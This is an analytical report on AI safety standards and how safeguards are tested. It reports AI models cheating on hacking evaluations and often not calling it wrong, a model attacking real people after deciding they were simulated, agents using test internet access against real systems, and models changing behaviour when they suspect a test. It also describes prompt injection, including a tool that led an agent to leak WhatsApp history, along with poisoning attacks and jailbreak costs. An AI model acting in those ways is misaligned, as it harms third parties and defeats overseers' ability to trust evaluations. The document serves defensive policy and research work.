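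The wide reading fits the text better. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also describes the Act as a precautionary law that requires providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply state-of-the-art measures. Article 9 covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the wide reading would not make them responsible for every crime. The face-recognition company could require a case number for every search and keep a log for supervisors, but it could not be expected to stop an officer from photographing the screen. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so courts have not had to choose between the readings.

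The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a separate part of identifying risks. However, StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* explains that the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the acceptable levels. A provider could therefore interpret misuse to include deliberate and unlawful use, list stalking by police officers as a risk, and still find that risk acceptable under its own criteria. The final standard would remove much of the legal doubt if it expressly included such use.

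The dispute matters less for chatbots because Article 9 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Their developers' duties come from other articles, and the Code of Practice explicitly covers malicious actors.

### One aim, three requirements

An auditor cannot check compliance with a standard that says only "reduce biological misuse." The table shows this aim written as a process requirement, a design requirement and a performance requirement.

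| Kind | Requirement | How a careless developer could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model helps novices make a known virus, and a senior manager shall approve the assessment | Hire testers who know little biology, give them two days and approve whatever they write |
| Design | The developer shall screen biology requests and answers with a classifier | Set the cut-off so high that the classifier hardly ever blocks anything |
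| Performance | The safeguards shall block at least 99% of the dangerous requests in an agreed test | Adjust the safeguards to the wording of the test |

More detailed requirements can close some of these gaps. The Code of Practice commits companies to using testers who have relevant expertise and are at least as good as the likely attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. The design requirement could specify which languages and services the classifier must cover, and the performance requirement could use questions that the developer has never seen.

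Even an honest score of 99% can give false comfort. Suppose that every rewording of a dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has only about a 5% chance. An attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 63% again, unless identity checks prevent the extra accounts. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and a single good trick may work every time. But the calculation shows why requiring one safeguard can achieve little unless the standard also requires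 the others that support it.

A better performance requirement would test all the safeguards together. For example, it could require that a red team with a biologist's knowledge, several accounts and 200 hours fail to get usable instructions for making the virus. The careless developer would find it harder to meet this requirement with a cheap filter, though it might still look for a weak red team.

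### Paperwork and outdated rules

A company can comply with much of the Code or AI 800-1 by producing documents. AI 800-1 suggests records for all 20 practices, and a well-staffed compliance department could write them even if the model were unsafe. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that companies choose their own tests, acceptable level of risk and safeguards. If so, complete records mainly show that a company followed its own plan.

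Defenders of flexible texts reply that fixed technical rules quickly become outdated. A standard that required a particular classifier might oblige companies to keep it after attackers had learned to defeat it. Companies would also have little reason to develop something better if auditors didn't count it towards compliance. The Code deals with this by requiring many of its measures to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without amendments to the text. However, a company and its regulator may disagree about what the state of the art is, and the company will usually know more about its own model.

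Signatories must keep a detailed description of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, so an investigator can later compare what the company knew with what it did. That may discourage a manager from approving a two-day assessment by unqualified testers, but the records do not help if nobody asks to see them.

A standard can avoid some of this conflict by specifying what companies must measure and letting them choose their safeguards. It could require every developer to report how many hours a skilled red team needed to get dangerous help, what share of honest requests the safeguards blocked, and how long the developer took to fix a newly discovered bypass. Those figures would remain useful even if developers replaced today's classifiers. They would also let a regulator compare companies and, once there is enough evidence, set minimum levels for the most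 dangerous uses.

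## Requiring protection against attacks on AI systems

A developer can screen every request from its customers and still lose control of its system to an outsider who tampers with the training data or steals the model. Protection against such attacks is easier to justify to honest customers than safeguards against misuse, because the attacks usually harm them too. But it is at least as hard to write into a standard, because attackers keep changing their methods.

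### Six kinds of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from. Suppose the CV-ranking program learns from recruiters' past invitations to interview. A dishonest agency submits a few dozen excellent but fictitious CVs, all listing the same made-up certificate. Recruiters invite these applicants, the program learns that the certificate predicts an invitation, and the agency sells the certificate to weak candidates. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote NIST's classification of attacks, says in GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough.

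In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a ready-made model that others may use as a component. Few companies train a language model from scratch, so the maker of the hiring program might download an existing one and build on it. If someone has altered that model to favour any CV containing a certain odd phrase, ordinary tests will probably miss the change, because ordinary CVs do not contain the phrase.

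An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a working model to make a mistake. A few stickers on a stop sign might cause a car's camera system to misclassify it as a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or the model.

Confidentiality attacks extract secrets from a system's answers. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on. Someone who knows a neighbour's medical details could enter them into an addiction clinic's model and infer from an unusually confident answer that the neighbour had been a patient there. An attacker who asks enough questions can also use the answers to train a copy of the model.

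The hidden instructions used in indirect prompt injection can be in anything an AI agent retrieves. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) mentions web pages, documents, tool results and support tickets. Job applicants who hide text in their CVs are using the same method if a language model ranks them.

The last attack is theft of the model's weights (its parameters). A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks, and can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. The developer cannot see how anyone uses the copy.

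### Article 15(5) and prEN 18282

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model itself, but does not explain how to counter them. JTC 21 has drafted a standard for this purpose, prEN 18282, which CEN put out for comment in May 2026. The draft leaves conventional computer security, such as protecting servers, to other standards.

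The draft sets out a chain of five steps:

1. **Circumstances.** The company describes where and how the system operates and which assets need protection.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** It looks for weaknesses specific to AI.
3. **Threats.** It identifies the attacks that could exploit those weaknesses.
4. **Risks.** It works out which of these matter and which it can accept, as part of its overall risk management.
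5. **Measures.** It selects and installs protection.

For each attack that Article 15(5) names, the draft groups the measures into five categories: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. "Control" has a narrower meaning than usual here, covering measures that limit the consequences of an attack over time, so a company has to plan for the case where the other four fail.

CEN sent the draft to its national members on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and the public enquiry in Germany closed in July. CEN plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, makers of hiring programs will have less than eight months to apply the standard before their legal duties begin.

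### Data poisoning in a hiring program

The table follows the agency's attack through the draft's steps. The entries are invented, and another company could reasonably choose different measures.

| Step | What the company might record or do |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Anyone can submit a CV online, and the program retrains every month on recruiters' invitations |
| Vulnerability | Strangers write part of the training data |
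| Threat | An agency submits fictitious CVs to make its certificate look valuable |
| Risk | Fairly likely, because the attack is cheap; serious, because honest applicants lose interviews |
| Prevent | Learn from an invitation only if the applicant came to the interview |
| Detect | Before each update, list the rare words that raise a CV's rank the most |
| Respond | Return to the previous version and tell recruiters not to rely on recent rankings |
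| Resolve | Delete the fictitious CVs, retrain the program and reconsider the applicants it ranked too low |
| Control | Prevent any single qualification from moving an applicant up more than a few places |

Some detection methods work much better than others. Suppose the agency has planted 60 fictitious CVs among 50,000. A reviewer who reads 500 CVs at random has about a 55% chance of seeing none of them, and may well mistake any they do see for good applications. But a list of the words that most influence the ranking would probably show the certificate near the top.

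The draft has a separate clause on testing resistance to poisoning. The company could add fictitious CVs to a copy of its training data and count how many it takes to get a weak applicant into the top ten. Another clause covers events that call for new tests, and this program's monthly retraining would clearly be one. Other clauses cover adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-teaming.

The company also has to consider how much the attacker knows when it runs adversarial tests. An applicant who has seen how the program weighs qualifications needs fewer attempts to fool it than one who is guessing, so a company that tests only against guessers will overestimate how well the program resists attack.

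The documentation clauses cover the same sequence, from circumstances to measures and tests, and add the instructions for use. If the agency's trick is later discovered, an authority can check whether the company overlooked the threat, deliberately accepted the risk, or installed a measure that failed.

### Weaknesses in the draft

JTC 21's draft defines cybersecurity risk in terms of "loss or disruption", and a note adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization". But a company with a poisoned hiring program may lose almost nothing, since it still fills its vacancies, while the honest applicants bear the loss. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of a similar problem. The draft's introduction does mention harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft separately repeats the AI Act's definition of risk, so the committee could solve the problem by rewriting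 the note.

The draft also lets a company use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided it can justify them in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because many of these techniques are immature. However, a company that spends little on security may claim that many techniques are unattainable, and an authority will need enough expertise to challenge such claims.

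It is harder to say how much resistance is enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises Article 15 for setting no metrics or thresholds for robustness, the ability to keep performing well when inputs change. The paper argues that a test means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. For example, a filter that selects videos for children should keep harmful videos out even if it rejects some good ones, while a shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most shoplifters.

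Like Bisconti and Galisai, they want standards for particular fields to supplement the general ones. They also propose a repository that companies can update with new methods. A standard for recruitment could set the number of fake CVs a program must withstand.

### ETSI's baseline

The telecommunications standards body ETSI finished its standard first. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles and covers almost all AI systems, apart from those that academics build only for research. It has less detail than JTC 21's draft on how to handle each attack and more on ordinary good practice, such as keeping an inventory of assets and being able to restore a version known to be safe.

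Some of its provisions would help against the dishonest agency. Developers must document where their public training data came from. They should also record the source and date of each item, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. If the hiring company kept similar records for CVs, it could find and delete everything that came from the same source.

Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A company that downloads a model could compare its hash with the published one to detect whether a compromised website had supplied an altered copy, but this check would not reveal whether the publisher had poisoned the model before calculating the hash.

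ETSI also requires developers to tell the companies that operate their systems about threats they cannot resolve, and those companies must tell their users. A buyer can then decide not to give an agent access to confidential files. However, the standard requires only "proportionate protections" against the theft of model weights, a phrase that could cover anything from basic to very strict security.

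### NIST's classification and control overlays

NIST has concentrated on describing attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by the attacker's goals, access to the system and knowledge of it. According to an OECD summary, it also assesses the limits of the defences against each attack. The document sets no requirements for companies, but it gives standards committees a common vocabulary.

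On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier editions used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to do so. The change does not limit the document to more advanced systems.

NIST also plans more practical guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. By late October 2026 the project had released an outline for only one of these, predictive AI. Agents are already on sale, but an American company that wants detailed federal advice on securing one has to wait.

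### Commitment 6 and the theft of weights

Article 15(5) does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity, and Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice sets out how they can meet it. As ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* explains, the commitment is meant to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft throughout a model's life. It covers buildings and equipment as well as software.

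The company first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the appropriate measures depend on this goal. The measures in METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the Code, include encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored access by staff.

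The size of a model's weights helps defenders somewhat, because larger files take longer to send over a network. A model with 400 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than seven days to send out the whole model, which gives the security team time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need less than two days. The limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the developer also needs physical security and checks on staff.

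Requiring companies to protect their models against state spies is difficult. The Code does not expressly require every company to plan for them, but a developer of frontier models could hardly claim not to expect them, since state-sponsored hackers already use such models. However, few companies could stop a determined intelligence service that is willing to bribe employees, so requiring them to do so might produce only false assurances. It would be more useful to make each developer tell the AI Office which attackers it believes it could not stop. Governments could then decide whether to help protect the model.

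The documents differ in which attackers they have in mind.

| Document | What it covers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | High-risk AI systems | "Malicious third parties"; the company makes assumptions about what they know |
| ETSI's baseline | Almost all AI systems | No particular group; each company analyses its own threats |
| NIST's classification | Attacks in general, with no requirements | All kinds, described by goal, access and knowledge |
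| Commitment 6 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Insiders, non-state outsiders and others the company expects |

An employee who poisons a hiring program's training data may not count as a "third party". JTC 21 should make clear that its standard covers insiders too, because they can often do the most damage with the least skill.

### Permissions for agents that attackers may deceive

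Engineers can make hidden instructions less likely to work, but no known method blocks them completely. Unlike a database, which can keep commands and data apart, a language model receives both as a single stream of text, with no reliable marker for the parts it should obey. In January 2024 NIST wrote that "there is no comprehensive or foolproof solution for protecting models against adversarial prompting" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *6th January 2024*). In the more recent European texts, ETSI warns that some additional risk will remain despite a company's controls, and the draft of prEN 18282 offers no guarantee against all attacks.

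The attack also seems to be spreading. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from Check Point, whose detections of hidden instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and Check Point has an interest in reporting one because it sells security products. But even a much smaller share would be a problem for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

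Some people conclude that a standard can only limit what a deceived agent can do, and this is largely right about harmful actions. For example, an agent that can read web pages, open its user's mailbox and send email could be tricked by hidden instructions on a web page into leaking the mailbox. The leak requires all three abilities at once, so if the agent had no access to the mailbox while reading unfamiliar pages, the same deception would leak nothing from it.

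Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that these limits have to be outside the model. An attacker's text can contradict an instruction never to email strangers, but a mail server that rejects unknown addresses will do so whatever the agent has read. Nannini and colleagues advise companies to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

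ETSI already requires companies to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. But a company selling a general-purpose assistant can argue that the assistant needs access to everything. A stricter standard would tie permissions to the task. For example, an agent booking a train could get access to the user's calendar and permission to spend up to €100, both expiring after an hour. The other systems must also be able to distinguish the agent from its user so that they can apply stricter rules to it. NIST has begun a series on this subject, which includes Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

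Limiting a system's permissions gives much less protection when the harm comes from the system's judgement. The hiring program needs permission only to rank applicants. If hidden text causes it to put a weak candidate first, it has stayed within its permissions and still harmed everyone ranked below that candidate. This also applies to many other high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for credit. A standard for these systems has to require measures that make the deception less likely to succeed. The company could remove text that a human reader would not see, score each CV separately so that one cannot affect the others, and regularly test the program with planted instructions. Some attacks will still work, but a standard can limit how many may succeed in a test.

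JTC 21's draft seems underdeveloped on threats to generative models, which get only about a page. It defines hidden-instruction attacks but doesn't give them the five separate responses it sets out for the other attacks. Nannini and colleagues examined the working documents of January 2026 and found that important research on attacks against agents had arrived too late to influence them. An agent that screens CVs, books interviews and writes rejections already counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so the committee should expand its clause on generative models before publication.

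Human approval can stop a deceived agent only if the person sees what the agent will actually do. SmarterArticles describes a demonstration from April 2025 in which the security company Invariant Labs built a tool that appeared to supply a random fact each day. The tool later changed its description so that the agent sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's number. The agent seemed to the victim to be sending an ordinary message. An approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and the full message, taken from the messaging program instead of the agent's summary.

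Approval also loses its value when people have to give it too often. An agent that asks for approval 200 times a working day makes about 4,000 requests a month, and a user who has approved thousands of harmless requests will probably approve a harmful one too. A standard should require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, and have software allow or block the rest. ETSI requires companies that rely on human oversight to verify the technical measures that support it. Companies could do this by mixing harmful test requests with genuine ones and counting how many the approvers reject.

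## Testing whether the safeguards work

A chatbot that blocks a thousand requests for help with fraud may still fail later, because fraudsters learn which requests came closest to working and build on those. Assessors therefore have to test the safeguards as an attacker would, and also check what the developer does after an attack succeeds.

### What an assessor checks

Assessors need to know what a model can do without its safeguards. If an unprotected model cannot help a novice make a virus, it hardly matters how well the safeguards block such requests. Only the developer can supply a version with the classifiers off and the refusals removed, so the assessor needs its cooperation. The assessor also has to work to get the model's best performance. When AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage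 points. An assessor who skipped that work would have underestimated what a patient criminal could do with the model.

The assessor then red-teams the system with its safeguards on, which means that people or programs attack it as an adversary would. Red teams mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. A jailbroken model may answer badly, so the assessor compares its answers with those of an unprotected model. AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information nearly as accurate as what a similar model would give without safeguards.

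Monitoring needs its own test. An assessor could open an account, behave like someone preparing a mass bank scam, and time how long the developer takes to notice. It could also try to return under another name, or report a new jailbreak and time the fix. When a customer uses an agent, the monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let such monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They were concerned with agents that misbehave on their own, but a developer trying to catch a criminal's agent has to read the same records.

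The assessor also reviews the developer's written argument that the model is safe enough. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on AI that speeds up AI research includes a list of limitations and rests on eight numbered claims, which a reviewer can challenge one at a time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer could examine a claim about misuse, such as "our filter stops novices", in the same way.

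A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot check the facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

### How much effort it takes to break a model

AISI's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert tried to get past the protection against biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second required a new method and more than seven hours of work, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

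This was progress, but it came from two systems in one of the best-defended fields. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, and basic, publicly available methods still worked on some of the newest. Protection outside biology was often much weaker, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the money and effort companies put into them.

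A newer comparison, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates how many dollars an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The nonprofit ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
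|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every field tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The figures are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it says a good result is "not a certificate of safety". The poor results are more informative than the good ones, because every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class with known defences. A standard could reasonably require developers' safeguards to withstand those attacks now.

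Claude Fable 5 shows that a good score guarantees little, since the US government had restricted the model only the month before because of a single jailbreak. Anthropic has since addressed that jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### Developers' own tests and wrongful refusals

Tests of safeguards also have to measure how often they refuse legitimate users. In early 2025, Anthropic published results on both jailbreak resistance and refusals for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by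 only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for about a week. Four people got through all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

In January 2026 the company reported that a successor refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At 10 million harmless questions a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 wrongful refusals, and 0.05% means 5,000. That is a large gain for honest biologists, if the protection is as strong as the company's tests suggest. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the successor and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak. The public demonstration is a reason for some caution, because members of the public found in days what a selected group had not found in months, although the public version was less restrictive.

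### The statistics of a clean test

Suppose that a red team makes 1,000 attempts and the safeguards block them all. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. The assessor wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean result would be a surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003

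So the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. At that rate, an attacker who also tries 1,000 times succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 95%

The true success rate of attacks may be far lower, or even zero. But the test cannot rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the red team will almost certainly get through. Testers can offer reassurance about an attacker only if they make many more attempts than the attacker will.

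| Attempts in the test, all blocked | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | Chance at that rate of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

Even in the last row, if 100 attackers make 1,000 attempts each, or 100,000 in total, the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 95%. Only automated testing can make that many attempts, which is one reason to generate attacks by program, as FAR.AI did. But a program's attacks tend to resemble each other, so the assessor may learn much less from 100,000 of them than the table implies.

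### Why real attacks are not independent

Attackers learn from one attempt to the next. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared the success rates of single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 closed models. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two models were almost equal against single-message attacks, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often against multi-message ones. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the multi-message attacks better than the single-message ones. A standard that specified only single-message tests would miss these differences.

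Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of request. A filter might block every harmful request except those in one unusual form, which it always lets through. It would get a perfect score on a test of a thousand harmful requests in ordinary forms. But once somebody finds the unusual form and posts it online, anyone who reads the post can get past the filter every time.

When a jailbreak is shared, the time and money spent finding it are spread across everyone who uses it. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find, the effort comes to about 25 seconds each. A $14,000 jailbreak would cost each of them $14. These people may never have tested the safeguards themselves, so their chances of success can't be estimated from the number of attempts they made. A developer that fixes a leaked jailbreak within hours may therefore offer better protection than one whose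 filter takes twice as long to break but stays broken for a month.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

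A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic looked for a connection by examining the model's internal activity during its audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore cannot tell how much to discount the audit.

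Some assessors have already limited their conclusions because of this problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misbehaviour but did not think it could learn much, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that this awareness increasingly affects tests that look only at a model's outputs.

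The problem is less severe for some safeguards against misuse, such as a separate classifier, which scores text whether or not the main model suspects a test. Tests of trained refusals are less reliable, since a model might refuse an assessor but help a real criminal. A model could also hide what it can do during capability tests. AISI's experiments confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, but by December 2025 AISI had not caught one doing so unprompted. An assessor can make tests more like real use by attacking through ordinary customer accounts at times the developer does not know in advance.

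Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to believe that nothing was real. That seems right, since a developer could otherwise excuse almost any bad result.

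### Cheating and outdated tests

Cheating can also make a model's score overstate its ability. In AISI's hacking tests, a model must follow set rules while breaking into simulated computers to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break those rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with five models tested 475 times each. These are minimum figures because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

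If nobody notices the cheating, the assessor credits the model with a skill it has not shown. Asking the model is not a reliable check, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore review the transcripts by hand before publishing results, and they believe no undetected cheating has inflated their scores. A developer in a hurry to release a model may not want to give them time for this. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

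Tests also become too easy. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. Once a model completes the hardest test available, the assessor knows only that its ability is at least that high. Two models that both pass could differ greatly in how much they would help a criminal, and the assessor would have no test for whether either had reached a threshold set above that level.

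Making tests harder and more realistic creates risks. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered the design of its tests. It resumed most of the work around the end of September. If a law required one institute to approve every release, a pause like this would mean either delaying new models or releasing them untested.

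### Who does the testing

Developers know their own models best and can test them every day, but they can also stop looking for flaws once the results are good enough to release a product. FAR.AI points out that developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, so a company with poor safeguards can report steady improvement and still be the easiest to attack.

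Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, in addition to assessing it themselves. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. These commitments are useful, but the company still chooses who tests the model before release.

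Evaluators have recently gained much deeper access in the United States, on terms that determine how much the public learns. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

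| Arrangement | What assessors see | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, earlier terms | For one review, only the internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | Employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| OpenAI and four assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

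The loss of the veto matters, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, presents it as the main point of the arrangement. The right to redact has also mattered a great deal. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. METR, which had far more access, published its findings in November on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

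Assessors who see more confidential information will have more to leave out of their reports, so heavy redaction does not prove bad faith. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Redaction is easier to justify for safeguards against misuse, because a description of a working jailbreak would help criminals. A standard could still forbid developers from redacting the number of hours the jailbreak took or the share of legitimate requests the filter refused.

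Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a strong reason to keep its client happy. A levy on large developers that a public body distributes among evaluators would weaken that incentive without costing taxpayers much.

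Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic even apart from money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about this difference, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The stronger claim, that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all, is harder to accept after METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold.

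Government testers do not need a developer's money, and they can use intelligence about real attackers that no company has. They may still need the developer's permission, as AISI does. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers but hopes to work out good practice with them that could later inform formal standards. The US government's test of hacking ability is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how good it is.

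None of the three kinds of assessor is sufficient alone, and lawmakers have only begun to specify how to combine them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard yet defines what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Such rules would stay useful for years, so a committee such as JTC 21 could write them. The rules could set the minimum access an assessor needs, bar anyone with shares in the developer, and require every report to state what the developer removed. They could also let a public body choose the assessor for the most dangerous models, which would prevent developers from choosing a weak one.

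## Enforcing the standard against developers
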